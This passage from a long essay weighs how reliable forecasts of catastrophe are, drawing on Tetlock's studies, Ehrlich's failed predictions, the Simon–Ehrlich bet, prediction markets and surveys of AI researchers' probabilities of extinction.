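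Near misses offer some further evidence. If disasters that kill everyone were common, we would expect to find traces of disasters that killed nearly everyone. A comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that the survivorship effect is weak for asteroids and supervolcanoes because scientists know of few such near misses, if any. The effect also can't explain much of the absence of nuclear war since 1945, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who remembered them.

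### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A very small probability is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed a correction for this while examining fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. The chance that matters to everybody else is

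P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1%, that possibility alone contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the total risk. The report's own figure adds almost nothing to this, so the best estimate is about 10,000 times the one in the report. The estimate would be about the same if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

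A 0.1% chance that the report is flawed may be too low an estimate. Journals formally retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite suggests that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The model or the underlying theory can also be wrong, as when American scientists misjudged how lithium would behave in the Castle Bravo bomb. The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that its theory, model and calculations are all good enough.

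The ceiling on natural risk needs the same correction. For the genus *Homo*, it is about 0.01% a century. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that figure is wrong, and the risk in that case would be 1% a century, the correction adds another 0.01% and doubles the figure. The evidence from mammals and early humans doesn't lower the ceiling, but it provides independent checks that reduce the chance of an unnoticed flaw.

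The correction hardly changes moderate estimates. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it changes 10% to 10.001%. But it lowers very high estimates. If an argument gives a 99% chance of extinction, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 5%, the corrected estimate is about 71%. A forecaster who is nearly certain of a good future also has to allow for the chance that their argument is flawed.

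### Does extinction by AI belong to any class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. They see three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic: count similar cases, deduce the answer from a reliable theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgment.

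Counting past cases works well for coin tosses and tolerably for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice of past data might change the estimate by about 20%. It is harder for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock suggested wider classes of events to count, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is far more unusual than a country leaving the euro. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

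Theory can make up for missing cases when the danger is purely physical. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that could end civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests helped scientists estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

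That leaves judgment, which people usually trust because of a forecaster's past results. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that, in practice, past results can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. On a mixture of ordinary questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, even with the scoring method that needs fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to work on its dangers or take up forecasting.

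Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of unique events to justify burdensome restrictions on AI, since the state owes people reasons they can examine. Instead of restrictions, they want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. When faced with the related complaint that they look only for overestimates of the risk, they answer that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable way to decide who should have to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

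A government has to decide something in any case, and its decision implies a view of the risk even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by a tenth, and officials value the loss at $100 trillion, roughly one year of world output and surely too little for extinction. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth having as long as the risk is above

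$1 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.01%

Every Laplace's rule estimate in the table is higher than that, so people who disagree about the reference class could still agree on the measure. If the measure costs $100 billion, the threshold rises to 1%. Someone who counts from 1945 would then accept it, and someone who counts from the beginnings of farming would reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for expensive measures like this one, where the decision depends on a number that nobody can justify. But officials who reject the measure as too expensive also rely on such a number, because they are acting as if the risk were below 1%.

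## How past forecasts of disaster and of progress turned out

Many forecasts of improvements and of disasters smaller than human extinction can now be checked, because the dates they gave have passed. They are the best available evidence on claim (c), that forecasts of catastrophe are too high, since we can't calculate a firm probability of humanity's future survival from its survival so far.

### Twenty years of expert forecasts

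Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test and reported it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, Tetlock gave experts questions with three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the answers according to how likely they thought each was, and Tetlock waited to see what happened. The project took almost 20 years. PaperBackSwap reports 284 experts and 82,361 forecasts, while other accounts put the number of forecasts nearer 28,000. The larger figure probably counts the rating for each of the three answers separately, since 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

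A common way to score such answers is to add up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the result, so lower scores are better. An expert who says 70%, 20% and 10% scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 if the first outcome happens. A bolder colleague who says 90%, 10% and 0% scores 0.02. But if the third outcome happens, the bold expert scores 1.82 and the cautious one 1.34. The bold expert does better by 0.12 in the first case and worse by 0.48 in the second, so bolder forecasts improve the average score only for people who are rarely wrong.

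According to Steve LeCompte's review of the book, the average expert did barely better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, and much worse than good statistical models. Experts did beat Berkeley students, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful" in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their politics. The hedgehogs, who relied on one big theory, did worse than the foxes, especially in long-term forecasts. LeCompte reports that moderates also forecast better than extreme optimists and pessimists. The optimists expected too many changes for the better, and the pessimists too many for the worse.

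Knowledge could even make hedgehogs less accurate. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that they use what they know selectively, to justify increasingly extreme predictions. They also learned little from their mistakes. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the amount by which people should change their minds after a forecast fails or comes true. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs made 19% of that change and foxes 59%. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of it and foxes 60%.

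Tetlock found that experts gave too much probability to rare events and to change in general, more so than well-informed people from outside the field. This is a little different from the claim people sometimes cite him for, that experts exaggerate the dangers in their own field. Rare events include peace treaties as well as coups, and Collins notes that experts were no more or less accurate on their own subject than on others.

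His results are a reason to lower confident forecasts of dramatic change, good or bad. That somewhat supports claim (c), but if forecasts of catastrophe and of a good future are too high by the same factor, correcting them doesn't change which is more likely. Nobody has tested whether an error in forecasting elections and economic growth carries over to forecasts of humanity's fate.

### The famines that Paul Ehrlich expected

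The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the usual example of a failed prophet of doom. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that the death rate instead fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while world population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion.

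Ehrlich's forecast was far too high. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) estimates that famines killed 128 million people from the 1860s to 2016, and he expected more deaths than that in a decade. Counting deaths from chronic hunger would narrow the gap, but his forecast about the death rate would still be wrong. Famine did strike Bangladesh in 1974, after floods led people to expect a shortage. Panic buying and speculation drove up prices, even though food per person hadn't dropped significantly. Ehrlich had instead predicted famine because there would be too many people for the food supply.

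The Los Angeles Times column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) lists further misses, including American water rationing by 1974 and food rationing by 1980. It also quotes a 1971 speech in which Ehrlich said he would take "even money" that England would not exist in 2000. Even money means a probability of 50%, so England's survival is only weak evidence against his judgment on that question. The rest of the list is stronger evidence against him, because he stated the famines as a certainty and missed so many forecasts in the same direction. The column also objects to an obituary that called his predictions "premature". That description resembles "right, but at the wrong time", one of seven excuses Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed.

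An earlier population forecast failed in another way. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls a paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. They assumed, correctly, that food would keep up with population, but they expected growth to accelerate until people were "squeezed to death". The precise date may have been a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the curve behind it fitted past population figures well:

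population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper published in 1960, gives a formula for world population. The formula predicts about 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were 4.1 billion. For 2000 it predicts 6.9 billion, and there were 6.2 billion, so someone who checked the forecast after 40 years would have found it only about 12% too high. For 2020 it predicts nearly 27 billion, more than three times the true figure.

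### A bet on five metals

Ehrlich also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought that people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 Simon invited Ehrlich to pick any raw materials he expected to become scarcer, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each, and the loser would pay the change in the total price after inflation. By 1990 all five metals were cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

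Many writers treat the bet as proof that doomsayers are wrong about resources, so several researchers have calculated who would have won it over other periods.

| Rerun of the bet | How they measured prices | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | After inflation | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 84 periods of 25 years | After inflation | 40.5% |
| Our World in Data, decades since 1900, each metal separately | After inflation | About half |
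| Pooley and Tupy, 110 ten-year periods up to 2019 | Against workers' wages | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, 73 periods, leaving out American wars | Against workers' wages | 69.9% |

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in 61.6% of 99 ten-year periods, and that the 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for him. They concluded that Simon was lucky. But a new period starts every year, so the periods overlap, and the 109 years of prices contain only about ten separate decades. Ehrlich's record is therefore roughly equivalent to six wins in ten, and a fair coin tossed ten times lands heads at least six times about 38% of the time.

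Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight?*, get a better result for Simon by dividing each price by hourly pay, so a metal counts as more abundant if a worker can buy it with less labour. This is a sensible measure of how well off people are, but the bet didn't use it. Wages can rise faster than the price of copper even while copper is getting harder to find. They also leave out wars, because the original contract would have been void if the United States had been at war on the day of settlement. Wars tend to raise metal prices, so leaving them out also helps Simon.

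*The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) found, across 42 commodities, that the winner depends on the period and the materials counted. The long-run record fits Simon's theory better than any single decade does. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that prices of the five metals in the bet are not much different from what they were in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. Ehrlich's theory implied a steep and lasting rise in prices.

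In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on a set of environmental and health indicators. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, in *Care to Wager Again?*, found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have done better on the measurable indicators over the first ten years. Simon's preferred measures also came out largely in his favour. Bryan Caplan argues in *Truth Serum* that a bet is informative only if both sides accept it, since anybody can propose lopsided terms. Still, the results for the two sets of measures are compatible, because the environment can get worse in many ways while people live longer and better. A forecaster of disaster therefore has to say whether she means harm to the environment or to human welfare.

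### Disasters that optimists missed

Optimists have made errors just as large. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, wrote in 1913 that the great European war, always threatening, would never come. In 1914 the British journalist H. N. Brailsford published his belief that the great powers would fight no more wars among themselves. Norman Angell made a more careful claim in *The Great Illusion*, though people often attribute the same mistake to him. He argued that a war between modern economies would ruin the winner too, which was largely right but didn't prevent the war.

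Investors also failed to foresee the First World War. The historian Niall Ferguson found that the prices of European government bonds hardly reflected a danger of general war until the last week of July 1914, a month after the assassination in Sarajevo. Yet some pessimists had predicted such a war. In 1887 Friedrich Engels wrote that eight to ten million soldiers would fight in a world war, that it would cause the devastation of the Thirty Years' War in three or four years, and that monarchies would collapse. He underestimated the size of the armies, but the rest of his description fits the war of 1914–1918 fairly well.

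The financial crisis of 2008 also surprised most forecasters. In April 2007 the International Monetary Fund judged that the risks to the world economy had become less threatening over the previous six months. A year later it put the chance of a global recession at 25%, but its central forecast for 2009 was still 3.8% growth. World output shrank slightly that year. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani found that economists' average forecast in April of the year before a recession predicted only five of the 153 recessions in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014.

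Some of that is extreme optimism, but a single best guess will also nearly always miss rare events. If a country has a recession one year in ten and nobody can tell which year, growth is the best guess every year, and it misses every recession. Without published probabilities, nobody can tell how far the economists' judgment was wrong.

Jordan and the economists made a different error from Tetlock's hedgehogs. They expected things to continue as they were, whereas extreme optimists expect great improvement. In 1954, for example, Lewis Strauss, head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, said the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Assigning a lower probability to every dramatic change would have improved Strauss's forecast and Ehrlich's but made Jordan's worse.

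### The Limits to Growth

It is harder to say whether *The Limits to Growth* failed. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In the "standard run", which assumed no major changes, industry and food production peak in the early twenty-first century and then collapse, and population falls some time later. Other runs assumed more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth, and some avoided collapse.

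Critics often say the book predicted that oil and metals would run out before 2000. This comes from a table of how long known reserves would last if use kept growing. If reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, they last

ln(1 + *r* × *s*) / *r* years

For oil, *s* was 31 and *r* was 3.9%, which gives 20 years, or until 1992. With reserves five times as large, the table gave 50 years, or until 2022. Oil did not run out by either date. Both figures assumed that use would keep growing at 3.9% a year, but it has since grown by only a little over 1% a year, and companies have found much more oil. Meadows and colleagues presented the table to illustrate how fast growth uses up a fixed stock, not to predict when oil would run out.

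The model's own curves have been more accurate. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared them with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted well. Gaya Herrington made the same comparison with newer data in 2021 and found that two other runs fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse from pollution, and the other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. The run in which people deliberately stabilise the world fitted worst.

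These comparisons are weak evidence about collapse, for the same reason that von Foerster's curve looked good in 2000. The runs stay close together while everything is growing and separate only when growth stops. In Herrington's two best-fitting runs, that happens at about the time her data end. The standard run predicts a steady rise in population and output until 2020, but Julian Simon would have predicted the same. The next 20 years should distinguish the two views much better than the last 50 have.

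### Warnings that people acted on

Some warnings lead people to prevent the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the gases out. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the agreement, in which 17% of global ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Chemists understand these reactions well, so we can be fairly confident that the warning was right and that the disaster would have happened without the agreement.

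It is still unclear how much more damage the year-2000 bug would have done without repairs. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries that had done much less, including Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. But those countries also benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed. The bug did cause some harm on a small scale. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in a screening test for Down's syndrome.

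A simple count of predicted disasters that never happened treats warnings that led people to prevent a disaster as false alarms, along with the baseless ones. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 50 sound and 50 baseless. People act on 40 of the sound ones and prevent those disasters. They ignore the other 60 warnings, and ten disasters happen. A historian will find that 90 of the 100 predicted disasters never happened, although half of the warnings were right about what would happen if nobody acted. Counting only the 60 ignored warnings is also misleading. Only ten of those came true, or one in six, because people had already acted on most of the sound ones.

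Forecasters can't use this defence for every failure. Ehrlich ruled it out when he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs". Some governments did act on fears like his, with policies that included forced sterilisation, but fewer births in the 1970s could not have saved many of the adults he expected to starve that decade. A forecast of what *will* happen should already allow for people's response. Someone who said in 1974 that the ozone layer had a 90% chance of collapsing would have given a good warning but a bad forecast. Estimates of extinction from AI are ambiguous in the same way, because a person may mean the risk if nobody acts or the risk given what people are likely to do.

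### What betting markets add

Prediction markets avoid some of these problems, because their questions have clear terms and closing dates and traders lose money when they are wrong. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 5 cents roughly means that traders give the event a 5% chance.

The fact that most questions on such sites end in "no" doesn't by itself prove that people expect too much to happen, though some traders think it does. If a site lists ten candidates for one job as ten separate questions, nine must end in "no" however good the traders are. Finding a bias requires comparing prices with results. If events priced at 10 cents happen 10% of the time, the prices are right even though 90% of those questions end in "no".

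On Kalshi, contracts on unlikely outcomes seem to be overpriced. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan (2025) studied more than 300,000 contracts and found that people who bought at under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Jonathan Becker's analysis of 72 million Kalshi trades found a much smaller bias, with 5-cent contracts paying out about 4.2% of the time, so the size of the bias is less clear than its direction. On Polymarket, Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther found no general overpricing of long shots, though traders were somewhat too inclined to bet on "yes".

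A high price for an unlikely event on a prediction market doesn't always mean that anyone expects it to happen. In 2025 Polymarket traders priced the chance that Jesus Christ would return that year at about 3%. Someone sure that he wouldn't could buy "no" for 97 cents and collect $1 at the end of the year, a return of about 3.1%. American government debt paid about 4%, so sceptics had little reason to correct the price. Prices of a few per cent on distant catastrophes may be too high for the same reason.

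These studies don't settle whether people overrate bad outcomes more than good ones, because they compare contracts by price and subject, not by whether the event would be welcome. Much of the trading is also on sport, where a result that is bad for one side is good for the other. A fair comparison would take dramatic events of both kinds with similar prices, such as a new pandemic and a cure for a major disease, and see which kind happened less often than the prices implied. It would need hundreds of each, because even if 100 events each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them did.

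### Forecasts that nobody can score

Lists of failed predictions, whether of disaster or of progress, are not random samples. People remember Ehrlich because he was famous and wrong, and Jordan because the war came a year later, but hardly anyone keeps a record of routine forecasts that a harvest would be normal. Tetlock found that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident, so judging all pessimists or all optimists by the best known ones will make their views look worse than they are. His study is better evidence than any list because he chose the questions before he knew the answers.

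The survivorship effect also distorts the record of extinction forecasts. Suppose experts on each of 100 planets give extinction a 20% chance, and the inhabitants of 20 planets die out. The experts were perfectly calibrated, but only the 80 surviving planets have historians to check the forecast, and to all of them it looks like a false alarm.

Bets also fail to show how likely people think disaster is. When Caplan offered to bet people who feared disaster, a reader at Econlib replied that he would lose either way, since if he won they would both be dead. Caplan later got round this by paying first. In 2017 he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If the delay didn't matter to Yudkowsky, he should have accepted only if he thought the world had at least a 50% chance of ending by then. But $100 at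 5% interest above inflation grows to about $189 in 13 years, so if he could otherwise have borrowed only at that rate, the bet was worth taking at any chance above about 6%.

The terms of such a bet therefore depend almost as much on interest rates as on how likely the bettors think catastrophe is. Forecasters' results on shorter-term questions are easier to interpret, and some people who have given a probability of extinction now have such results, including the participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. These results measure how well a person forecasts events a few years ahead, a skill that may not carry over to forecasts about the end of the century.

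## What forecasters now say about good and bad outcomes from AI

Nobody can score the accuracy of an extinction forecast, but a survey can show whether people who study AI think catastrophe or a good future is more likely. Few surveys cover both. The longest-running one that does is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, have run four times since 2016.

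AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Their mean probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. When Grace and colleagues pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

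The median doubled in about a year, from 5% in 2023, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean for the same question rose less sharply from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023.

### Hope and doom in the same answer

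Those figures cover only catastrophe. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to suppose that people build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The 2016 medians below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2022 figures come from the AI Impacts wiki.

| Long-run result | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 |
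|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| Neutral | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Total | 80% | 60% | 99% |

Each researcher's five answers add up to 100%, but the medians don't have to. Suppose three people assign probabilities to a good, a neutral and a bad future, and each gives a different outcome 90% and the other two 5% each. The median for every outcome is 5%, so the medians add up to 15%. Means always add up to 100% before rounding, and rounding explains the 99%.

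Medians can also put two outcomes in the wrong order. If five people all give an extremely good outcome a 10% chance, and three of them give an extremely bad outcome 5% while the other two give it 60%, the good outcome has the higher median (10% against 5%). But the bad outcome has the higher mean (27% against 10%). In 2022 the good outcome had both the higher median and the higher mean. On average, the researchers thought an extremely good outcome was about 1.7 times as likely as an extremely bad one, which they gave a 14% chance.

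In the 2023 survey round, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, according to AI Impacts, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely also gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The 68% figure covers good and bad outcomes of every size, so it would include someone who expects mildly good results but thinks an extremely bad outcome is more likely than an extremely good one.

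Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed its question on extinction. Support theory gives some reason for concern, since it predicts higher answers when a question names only doom than when it names doom as one of five outcomes. The medians show little sign of this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that the 2023 median was 5% for the five-outcome question and for two of the three direct questions about extinction, and 10% for the third. People's preference for round numbers could still hide an effect of a few points.

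Wording had a far larger effect on the dates. In the fourth round, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042. When Grace and colleagues asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to justify. It suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast.

The same researchers also worry about many harms besides extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Because deepfakes already exist, a person can worry more about them than about a catastrophe they consider 10% likely.

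### Who answered

Grace and colleagues wrote to 19,874 addresses for the fourth round of their survey and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Those who didn't reply may think differently. If people who put the chance of doom at 10% or higher were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34% rather than the 51% among respondents.

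Grace thinks worried researchers probably haven't inflated the results much. In the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Researchers who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of doom, the same as everyone else.

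This last comparison is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the median, but it also raises doubt about how informative the median is. Someone who gives an outcome a 5% chance, but can't remember ever thinking about the subject, may just mean "unlikely". If people who have thought about it for years typically give the same answer as newcomers, either the newcomers guessed well or the years of thought didn't improve the estimate much.

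The sample may also leave out some of the people who worry most. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the venues Grace draws on. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff may know more about what their systems can do, but people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to work at these companies.

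Self-selected samples can give very different results. Before the talks at a public Harvard event on AI and existential risk, the audience answered a version of Grace's question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons for the difference besides self-selection, including two years of AI progress, a change in the wording, and having people choose a range instead of entering a number.

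The share of specialists who expect a good result also varies between surveys. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that only 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public view AI's long-term impact favourably. In both surveys, people who work on AI were more hopeful than the public. They may know more about it, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their own work.

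### A panel that asks about harms and benefits separately

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past tournaments) and members of the public every few weeks or months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth set of answers, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

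One question was about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. An event of this size would be a setback, about as deadly as a bad train crash, so these forecasts are weak evidence about the chance of doom. They show, however, that superforecasters don't dismiss every warning about AI.

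The institute asked for separate estimates, under slow and rapid progress, of the chance of a much larger disaster in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
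|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% for rapid progress and the 10% in Grace's survey refer to different outcomes. The disaster in the panel's forecast could be a setback, while Grace's question also covers humans permanently losing power without anyone dying.

An overall estimate also needs the chance of each scenario. If a forecaster gives rapid progress 25%, slow progress 35% and something in between 40%, and puts the in-between risk at 5%, her total risk by 2100 is

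0.25 × 10% + 0.40 × 5% + 0.35 × 2% ≈ 5.2%

The panel's published figure for rapid progress can't go directly into this formula, because it is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. Experts predicted what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI, and their average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a probability and changed the wording after readers objected. The predicted share equals the probability only if the panellists will all agree in 2030. If they will be split whatever happens, 23% of them might choose the rapid scenario even though there was never a real chance of a majority for it.

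In these forecasts, faster progress makes the catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100. Panellists attributed this to people having less time to adapt. Faster progress should also bring benefits sooner. The institute said its next set of questions would be about benefits and that it expected the answers to be "an interesting counterpoint".

The panel's earlier answers give some idea of how much experts expect AI to achieve, but not of whether they expect the results to be good. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", but a technology can transform society without improving it. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics,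 and another quarter gave 30% or less. Solving one wouldn't make people in general better off.

To compare benefits with harms fairly, forecasters would need to judge outcomes of similar size. One crude measure of size is years of life. If a catastrophe kills 10% of people and each loses 40 years, the loss averages four years per person. AI-driven medicine that adds four years to everyone's life would be a benefit of the same size. This method doesn't work for extinction, which also prevents every life that might have come later.

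### Twenty-four risks and no benefits

A larger group of experts, asked a different kind of question, gave more alarming answers. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030.

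"Catastrophic" here means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The 24 risks include inequality and unemployment, either of which could cause $100 billion in losses without bringing humanity close to extinction. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five were still above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These numbers can't simply be added together, because the risks overlap heavily. A single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive pressure. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but 10% if they were all aspects of one event.

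The LEAP answers suggest a number near the bottom of that range. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%. This is only approximate, because multiplying medians isn't strictly valid and LEAP did not count damage to democracy. Still, it is odd that one panel's answers imply about a 16% chance of any event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, while another panel gives more than 10% to each of 18 risks.

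Listing 24 dangers may have raised the estimates, as support theory predicts, and so may the choice of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines an expert as someone with substantial knowledge, experience or research related to "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". Such people are well informed, but many may already have been worried about AI. The study also didn't ask about benefits, so it can help rank dangers but can't show whether catastrophe is more likely than a good future.

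### The tournament of 2022

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most clearly in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, argued in teams, read the other teams' arguments, and could win money for both accuracy and persuading people. The two groups' final median forecasts were far apart.

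| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

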